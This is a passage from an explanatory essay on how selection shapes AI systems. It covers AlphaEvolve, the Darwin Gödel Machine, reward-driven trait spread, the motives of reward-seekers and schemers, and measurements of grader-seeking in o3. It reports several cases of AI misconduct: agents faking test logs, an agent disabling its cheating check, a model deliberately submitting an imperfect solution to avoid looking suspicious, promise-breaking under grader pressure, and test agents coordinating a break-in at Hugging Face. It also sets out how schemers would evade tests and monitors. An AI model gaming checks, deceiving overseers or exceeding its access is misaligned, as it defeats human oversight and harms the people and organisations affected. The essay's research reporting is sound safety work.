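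If the database kept only the highest scorers, near-copies of one program would soon fill it, and selection can't improve a population whose members are all alike. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows two methods from earlier evolutionary software. It divides programs into islands, which are populations that evolve mostly separately, and it keeps the best program of each of several types. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and complexity as ways to define a type. If types are defined by length, a short program can survive alongside a long one that scores better.

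### What AlphaEvolve found

The schoolbook way to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with four rows and four columns takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. The method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so the reduction is greater for larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. AlphaEvolve found the method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It took 15 mutations to turn a standard search program into the successful one.

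The group also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, when the previous record was 592.

At Google, one of the most useful results was a formula a few lines long. The company's data centres have to assign each incoming job to a machine, and if a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are free, those processors sit idle. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each suitable machine the score

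−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms favour balance. A machine on which the job would use half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would use 90% of the processing power and 10% of the memory scores about −10.

AlphaEvolve evolved this rule in a simulator that used records of past workloads. Engineers checked it on recent workloads not used in selection, then installed it throughout Google's data centres. Measurements there confirmed the simulator's results, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Engineers can read the rule, unlike Thompson's circuit, and this was one reason they preferred it to a system trained by reinforcement learning.

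In another task, AlphaEvolve evolved rules for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real AI chips. The winning candidate made the operation 23% faster on average than the experts' version and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's mutations, so the system slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on. This is self-improvement, but a 1% saving is far from a runaway feedback loop.

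These results show that internal selection can produce programs that work well on real machines, but each task had an automatic test. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, which rules out most of drug development.

### Why an informed proposer needs fewer trials

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, also used a language model to write mutations, but it needed millions of samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from more capable models. AlphaEvolve also gives its models more information about the problem, so we can't credit the whole difference to any one change.

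Blind mutation would do far worse than either. In the matrix work, one of AlphaEvolve's changes added about 40 characters to switch to a slightly different training method and turn on an option called weight decay. Choosing 40 characters at random from a set of 100 would produce that text once in 10⁸⁰ attempts. Selection couldn't build the line one character at a time, because a program containing half of it wouldn't run. But a language model was trained on many other programs that contain this change. If it proposes the change once in every 100 attempts, the search needs about 100 trials on average.

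Picking out those 40 characters from all the possibilities takes about 266 bits of information. The evaluator supplies about 7 of them by picking one proposal out of 100, and the rest come from the model's training on code that people have written.

Older methods mutated programs using rules that researchers wrote, such as swapping one working expression for another, so comparing them to random typing is a little unfair. But good rules are hard to write, and they may miss what matters in a particular field. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the newer approach to *Evolution through Large Models*, in which Joel Lehman and colleagues used language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators".

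AlphaEvolve needs both an informed source of variation and a way to accumulate its successes. Novikov and colleagues tested the need for accumulation by giving the model the same starting program again and again, so that no improvement could build on another. With the same computing budget, the results were clearly worse than the full system's on both problems they tried. On the matrix problem, they also kept the evolution but used only a small model, and the results were again worse.

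### An agent that rewrites its own code

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. A coding agent is a program that gives a language model instructions, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. Evolution changes only this program, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The starting agent had just two tools, a command line and an editor that could only view or overwrite whole files.

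Each cycle begins by choosing a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen, and that chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. As a simplification, suppose an agent's weight in this choice were its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent with a score of 50% and four children would have a weight of 0.10, while an agent with a score of 20% and no children would have a weight of 0.20.

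The parent reads the logs of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The resulting child tries ten tasks, then larger sets if it does well enough. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents.

The group ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, one run took about two weeks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%, comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A good programmer might have made the same kinds of changes. For example, agents gained a tool for replacing a single passage in a file, and began making several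 attempts at a task and choosing the best.

Two comparison runs tested which parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine mattered. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so improvements in its descendants never helped produce later modifications. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version that could still edit code, so a bad change held back everything after it. The full system beat both. It also benefited from keeping agents that a stricter selector would have discarded, since two ancestors of the final SWE-bench winner scored worse than their parents.

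Much of the improvement carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The agent selected on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, almost as much as the agent selected on Polyglot itself. The agent selected on Polyglot transferred much less well, solving only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks. When the researchers replaced the SWE-bench agent's language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent using the same model.

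Some of the measured gain was specific to the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used for selection. The winner scored 38% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been easier. Nearly a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the full benchmark, as we would expect from the winner's curse.

### The agent that removed the evidence

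The agents sometimes faked their tests. When its input became very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would write a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it produced a log of six passing tests that had never run. Such logs then became part of its input, so it later treated its code as tested. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* counts this as the system hacking its reward function. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the fake logs to the underlying model, and nothing suggests that selection produced them.

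The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour through selection. They made the agent's code add markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. For each task, an agent could earn one point for avoiding these imitations and then up to one more for using real tools throughout. The researchers ran 150 cycles, tested each agent on three tasks, and hid the checking code from the agents.

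Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried ideas such as deleting fake tool results from the text. Agent 114 got a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, despite instructions not to change them. The checking code then found no markers in the model's text and wrongly reported that the problem was gone.

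The edit looks like routine tidying, with a comment explaining that the new code uses a structured format instead of text markers. We can't tell from this whether the model was trying to defeat the check. Selection favors the edit either way, because it raises the score from 1.67 to 2 and higher scorers are more likely to become parents. A language model's informed edits save many trials in legitimate work, but they can also produce a shortcut quickly. The model can write a working bypass in a single edit, while Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved past a test through blind mutation.

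Hiding the checking code seems to have helped somewhat, since the researchers saw more cheating when agents could read it. They caught agent 114 by inspecting the archive, which preserves every change to every agent.

### How much room the selector leaves

The tasks in these two projects differ in how far a candidate could raise its score without doing what the researchers wanted.

| Task | What the selector measured | What a candidate could change | How the score could mislead |
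|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices | Number of multiplications in an exact method | The program that searches for methods | Hardly at all |
| Speeding up AI training | Running time on real chips | How to split the calculation, but not the arithmetic | The sizes tested may not be typical |
| Assigning jobs to machines | Results in a simulator using past workloads | The ranking of machines already known to be suitable | Future workloads may differ |
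| Improving a coding agent | Share of benchmark tasks solved | All of the agent's code | The tasks cover only some of what makes code good |
| Stopping fake tool use | Markers in the model's text | All of the agent's code, including the part that writes the markers | Removing the markers gives a perfect score |

An exact check leaves the least room for error. If the 48 products combine to give the right matrix, the method is correct, regardless of what proposed it or why. Measuring a program's speed is nearly as reliable, provided that the program still gives the right answer. Google's engineers ensured this by letting evolution change only how the calculation was divided up.

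A benchmark leaves more room for flawed programs to score well because it only samples the work that people care about. An agent could pass all its tests with code that is insecure or hard to maintain. The marker episode had a different cause, since the candidate could alter the evidence before it reached the selector. Recording tool use in software that the agents couldn't edit would have fixed that, but adding more tasks wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems include a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

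Even in mathematics, someone has to write the right test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent months working out the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw what the system produced.

### Later systems

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google engineers regularly use the system in designing the company's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that uses the same approach and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

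Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change how it picks parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This makes sense because the original system's best agent had some mediocre ancestors. Group-Evolving Agents, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) covers, selects groups of agents that share their experience. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps a pool of failed tasks, so each modification draws on more informative evidence without extra testing.

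The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving its own code. That is plausible for coding, but an agent selected for writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting software. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes a more basic change by letting an agent, called a hyperagent, edit both the part of itself that does the task and the part that writes new agents. The method of producing variation can therefore evolve too. People fix less of the process in advance, though the agents don't need to be able to change their own scores.

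### Who selects when AI does the research

AI systems now do a substantial share of the work at the leading companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

OpenAI measured how often its agents finish the tasks researchers give them. *Research acceleration* (2026), a post OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished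 models.

An agent's work resembles AlphaEvolve only when an automatic test compares many attempts and the best ones become the starting point for more. Neither company's figures measure how often this happens. When an engineer gives an agent a task, reads the result and accepts it, there may be only one candidate, and the engineer does the selecting. Evolution like AlphaEvolve's probably makes up a much smaller share of AI development than 26% or 46%.

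In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, software selects which programs to keep, but people choose what the software measures and whether to use the winning program. People have a similar role in AI research more broadly. In an earlier post also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that people still choose its research goals and which findings to pursue, and still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal part of what its agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

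So people still act as breeders, but they can examine less and less of the stock. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. AI systems are also taking over some of the judging. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and Anthropic's 26% estimate relies on ratings from its own models.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. These choices are also a form of selection, since they determine which lines of research the company continues and which it drops.

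## Reinforcement learning: which traits spread when a model is trained on reward

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of separate programs and builds on the best ones. Reinforcement learning usually works on a single model, so the variants are different ways that model might behave. As training strengthens behavior that scores well, some traits spread to much of what the model does and others disappear.

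Developers don't choose which habits a model learns from the grader they pick. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes models that had to work out a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The grader didn't test whether an answer contained a general rule. Models trained against it stopped looking for rules and instead listed the right label for each train. These lists passed the check but couldn't be used to label new trains.

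### How a habit spreads

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a coding problem. In 4 of them it tests its code before submitting, and these score 0.8 on average. The other 12 average 0.4. Common training methods score each attempt relative to the overall average, which is 0.5, so the attempts with testing get +0.3 on average and the rest get −0.1. The update makes testing more likely. As in the Price equation, the habit spreads because it covaries positively with the score. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some training of this kind takes the form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how fast a type spreads when it does better than average.

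Unlike separate organisms, the attempts all come from the same parameters, so strengthening one kind of attempt also alters the others. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) compares this to a 1979 equation by the geneticist Russell Lande, which describes how breeding for one trait also changes other traits that depend on the same genes. In a network, some combinations of parameter changes affect behaviour far more than others. In the reasoning models the paper covers, the most responsive combination had 10 to 100 times the weight of a typical one.

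A trait can therefore spread even though it goes with lower scores. Suppose the covariance between answer length and score is −2, the sum of +1 along the most responsive combination and −3 along all the others. If the first counts 50 times as much, the net push on length is 50 − 3 = +47, and answers get longer. *Steepest Paths First* gives this explanation for why some models wrote longer answers although longer answers scored worse. The Price equation still holds, but the difference goes into its transmission term. So when a trait becomes more common during training, we can't assume that the grader favoured it.

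A habit also has to appear before training can strengthen it. A small training run might have 100 steps, each with 32 tasks and 16 attempts per task, for a total of 51,200 attempts. A habit that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would appear about 51 times, but one that occurs once in a million would have only about a 5% chance of appearing at all, however well it would have scored. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives, since the grader evaluates only those that the model tries out.

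*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this in a game where a key usually worked, but the agent sometimes did better to switch to a hammer. When 1 in 23 decisions in the original training text was a switch, the model learned when to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key, and the model played worse than before. In one run the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned a general tendency to switch because switching had succeeded elsewhere. Much of the concern about training on reward is that motives might generalise in the same way.

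### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies this reasoning to motives. It uses the term "cognitive patterns" for computations inside a model that influence its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot reach for rubbish when rubbish is in view. A pattern has more influence when the model's behaviour depends on it more strongly or in more situations. We should expect a trained model to contain patterns that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected.

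Mallen and Shlegeris define a motive as a pattern that favours whatever actions the model expects to lead to a particular result. The result can be as large as gaining long-term power or as small as closing every open bracket. They use motives to predict behaviour and don't claim that the network has a distinct part for each.

Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a network trained to judge answers. The causes and effects run roughly like this:

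actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after release → long-term consequences

To predict whether training will favour a motive, we find its goal in this graph and ask whether pursuing it would raise the reward. Trying to pass tests would raise it. Suppose instead that the model wants a high number in the log file that records rewards. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file without changing the reward that training uses, pursuing the motive no longer raises that reward. So whether training favours a motive can depend on the model's abilities and on what the developers have left accessible to it.

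The motives that developers intend usually aren't the ones that score highest. If 1 test in 50 is wrong, a model whose goal is to pass tests will give the wrong answer that test requires, and so outscore a model whose goal is to write correct code. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves an extreme version of this for an agent that has to weigh a task against another objective. In a sandbox where only the task counts, selection favours the agent that always puts the task first, whatever objectives its designers gave it, because selection acts only on what the agent does.

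One remedy is to fix the tests. Developers can also change the instructions to match what the tests reward, a method called inoculation prompting. If the instructions allow the model to exploit a faulty test in this exercise, a model that does so is still following instructions, so training is less likely to weaken its tendency to follow them.

### Motives that could earn the highest score

Mallen and Shlegeris describe several very different motives that could all earn the maximum reward in their simple graph.

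A fitness-seeker is a model that aims to be selected, or aims for something that leads almost directly to being selected. Reward-seekers are the best-known type. Another is the influence-seeker, which aims to keep its influence in the released model and would give up some reward now to protect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is not special within this family, and that it is far from certain any fitness-seeker will arise.

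Schemers have goals that being selected would help them achieve later. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future has a reason to score well now, because it can do more to increase their number if it is released than if it is deleted. Almost any long-term goal would give it the same reason, and most would also give it a reason to seek power after release. But scheming can also lower a model's fitness. A schemer might try to copy itself out of the company's computers or deliberately do poor safety research. If it mistakes a trap set by developers for a real opportunity, they may train the tendency away.

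The remaining possibility is a mixture of narrow drives, each useful in some situations, that together score well. Such a model might have one drive to pass tests when it writes code and another to sound polite in conversation. Anthropic researchers have found something like this in a model that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. A mixture does badly in new situations that none of its drives suit, and training in those situations strengthens more general motives instead. But a few drives may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grader.

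Developers test a model trained with reinforcement learning before releasing it, and may change the training and try again. This adds another round of selection with different criteria. In one such test, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Motive | What the model does in an honest test | What it does after release |
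|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Takes the reward and gives itself away | May act as though training were still going on |
| Influence-seeking | Turns the reward down to stay in use | Tries to remain in use |
| Scheming | Turns the reward down to stay in use | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Mixture of narrow drives | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives |
| Following the developers' intentions | Turns the reward down | Does what they intended |

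An honest test is therefore good at finding reward-seekers, but a capable schemer passes it just as a well-intentioned model does. If developers discard every model that fails and have no other way to recognise schemers, their testing may make the models they release more likely to be schemers.

### Where the initial tendencies come from

The motives that training selects depend on which ones the model had at the start. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian updating, in which the final odds depend on both the initial odds and the evidence. They don't expect even dangerously capable AIs to have the fittest possible motives, because training won't optimise behaviour that far. They suggest that many current models finish training without cheating in ways that would have earned more reward, because they never tried to.

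Most of a language model's initial tendencies come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that descriptions of AI in this text affect how well aligned the model becomes. Later training weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train the model to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Google DeepMind researchers traced many of the safety-related traits of the company's Gemini models to it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report that filtering out examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning and showed negative emotion, confusion about the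 date, and a readiness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test.

Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, the researchers could remove both traits by having a different model write the answers, but not by deleting the prompts from the training data. Filtering is a kind of selection, but it fails here because examples that don't visibly show the trait still pass it on. Engels and Nanda list several possible explanations but don't know which features of the data are responsible. The result suggests that the grader doesn't cause every bad habit, because a model can have the habit before any grader scores it.

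Mallen and Shlegeris consider other influences, some of which conflict. A general motive may need fewer parameters than a long list of narrow drives, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming. There are far more long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours scheming. But a schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the current task, and training may favour models that skip this step. A schemer that only seeks reward during training might also become a plain reward-seeker, as it gradually loses the unused part of its motive. Nobody has quantified any of these influences, so their model is better at listing the possibilities than at estimating how likely each is.

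It also leaves things out, as Mallen and Shlegeris say. An early penalty may stop a model from ever trying a subtler version of the same trick, so the order of events can matter in ways that one fixed graph can't represent. Copies of a model that share a memory might pass habits to one another without further training. And if AI systems eventually design their successors in fine detail, selection by behaviour may explain little about those successors.

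### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Arguments about which motives spread have mostly been qualitative. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed a way to measure the forces involved. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Like the Price equation, it addresses why a trait becomes more common, in this case during a model's training, and which pressures are responsible. The researchers checked the framework against several training set-ups and models. Knowing why a trait spreads helps developers choose a remedy. If a dishonest habit spreads because the grader rewards it, they should fix the grader, but that won't help much if the habit spreads because it shares parameters with a useful one.

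The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare. This requires sufficiently varied training, and more variety the rarer reward-seeking is at the start.

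Training a model in more environments can favor general patterns over narrow habits. Suppose a general pattern, such as working out what the grader rewards, starts with a ten-thousandth of the influence of a narrow habit that helps in only one environment. Each round of training in an environment where a pattern helps multiplies its influence by 1.1, and there are 120 rounds in all. In a single environment, both patterns gain equally, so the narrow habit stays 10,000 times as strong. If the rounds are split evenly between two environments, each with its own narrow habit, each habit gains from only 60 rounds while the general pattern gains from all 120, so each habit ends up only about 33 times as strong as the general pattern. With ten environments, the general pattern ends up about three times as strong as each habit.

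The calculation assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the next, which may be far from true. It also favours any general strategy, including an honest effort to do what the developers wanted, if graders reward that effort everywhere. Variety alone therefore makes general strategies more competitive but doesn't make a model a reward-seeker. Which general strategy wins depends partly on the mistakes that graders have in common.

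### Whether o3 learned to please its grader

A model aimed at doing good work and a model aimed at getting a good score behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a difference between what the grader rewards and what the people it stands in for want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this by changing what models believed.

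The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and discussion threads. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The styles differed only in harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better programming. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, because the model could then have imitated the behaviour without any tendency to favour the grader.

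Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier but less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the set-up as a test and choose whatever it thinks will look good. The experiment also needs two opposed preferences, so that the model has to take a side. Describing only the grader's preference failed in an earlier version. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when its documents said that EU law preferred a certain style, the model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

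Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please different parties: the grader, users, or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to o3 on 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, o3 increasingly favored the grader over the other parties, while its choices between the others changed comparatively little.

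In one coding task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete the task only by breaking that promise. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. According to the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred completing the task. Early in training, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. The first copy's odds of breaking the promise were about twice the second's early in training and about 68 times the second's late in training. If the model had been following OpenAI's leadership, the second copy would have broken its promise more often than the first.

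The documents explain little of the 87%, because the late version already broke its promise at about that rate before it saw any of them. Nearly all of the gap came from the other copy, which became much more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A likely reason is that o3 already assumed graders reward finished tasks. Late in training, its honesty seems to have depended on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

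The researchers also applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning one way to exploit graders seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3 using the same kind of contrasting documents and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model that suits this test because its developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The result is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces a reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence about o3, because the two models differ in their training tasks, in how much training they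 had and in what they were like beforehand. The argument about variety suggests that the tasks explain the different results, but two models aren't enough to tell.

### Training for good traits

If motives can spread from one kind of task to many others, good motives should be able to spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations in which each trait was hard to live up to. In one, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant mentioned earlier and asks about it. The scoring guide rewards the assistant for plainly withdrawing the claim and for not inventing another source.

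These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing, but only on ordinary data. The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

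The researchers also ran a version in which all the added conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for cheating in code and for deception in its reasoning. In another version, they left out health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations. The models had therefore learned something broader than how to answer particular kinds of question.

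It is less clear what they learned. A model that came to value honesty would improve on these evaluations, but so would one that learned that graders like honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may do well on alignment tests for the wrong reason. The good behaviour was harder to undo, which is some evidence for the more hopeful explanation. When Jagadeesh and colleagues went on to train both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the one with beneficial training kept better alignment scores. A more direct test would be to give that model contrasting beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

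Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data because OpenAI hadn't released its own. They reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but the results were much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their invented conversations weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

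Bad traits can spread in the same way, though they don't always. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews the evidence. In one well-known experiment, supervised training on examples of insecure code, with no grader, led models to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Anthropic later gave models documents about cheating and found that the ones that learned to cheat on its real coding environments also engaged in sabotage and pretended to be aligned. Three remedies worked, including inoculation prompting. The models trained for the essay learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone and did not become seriously misaligned in other ways. So whether cheating leads to worse behaviour seems to depend a good deal on the rest of the training.

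### When the model understands the selector

Language models are trained on text that discusses graders, rewards and training, so a model can infer what a grader will probably reward and do it on its first attempt at a new task. A finch's behaviour can't depend in this way on what natural selection is about to favour, because a finch knows nothing about selection.

Some models already reason about how they will be graded. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned their graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to suit them in 39–42%. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of technical data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user's request. In up to a third of attempts on these evaluations, the model searched for the grader, for example by opening the grading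 program.

A model can recognise that it is being graded and still be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes a model that correctly identifies an alignment test, in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. By the end of capabilities training, some of this reasoning had become so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model had concluded it was in training. A model that seeks reward but misjudges what earns it may therefore do something that its developers don't want and its grader doesn't reward.

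Reading the model's reasoning won't always reveal this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, which monitored the network's internal activity. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In another model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the training reward. That suggests thinking about the grader had helped the model earn reward, as a trait must do to spread.

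If a model understands the grader well enough, we may no longer be able to infer anything about its motives from its score. Suppose a schemer and a well-intentioned model behave identically in training. Scheming then has no covariance with reward, so selection doesn't change how common it is, however long training continues. If it starts at 10%, it stays at 10% unless something else changes it. But a small difference in behaviour is enough to change this. If the extra reasoning that scheming requires reduces its odds by 1% in each round, its share falls from 10% to less than 0.1% after 500 rounds. A schemer is therefore safest from selection if its motive hardly affects its behaviour until after release.

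A model that expects training to remove one of its goals might also try to protect that goal by behaving as the grader wants, so that the grader finds nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, and their method can't distinguish it from wanting reward for its own sake. The two could lead to very different behavior after release, because an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect its goal.

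Punishing bad behaviour more often is risky, as Charles Ofria's experiment with self-copying programs suggested. Developers can add a monitor that lowers the score when it detects cheating, but any cheating it misses still gets a high score. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that training can therefore teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't notice. A model that understands monitors might find such a way quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos once gained access to a task's answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

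Hu and colleagues propose letting the model learn to cheat, but only in a separate set of parameters that developers delete after training. When the monitor detects cheating, their method confines the resulting update to those parameters. In their experiments, this could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, presumably because detected and undetected cheating relied on some of the same parameters. They used only small models and simple monitors, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a model that knows about the monitor and has its own reasons to avoid it.

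## The 2026 test incidents: skills from training used on real computer systems

AI companies train models on large numbers of software tasks, mostly in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything else. They also test how well each model can break into software, to learn which safeguards it needs. During such tests in 2026, models from four companies entered other organisations' computers. These unplanned incidents are useful evidence on whether abilities that training selected inside a company's computers also work outside them.

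### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while taking a test called ExploitGym. Each of the test's 898 tasks gives an agent a real program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

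METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents ran commands on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

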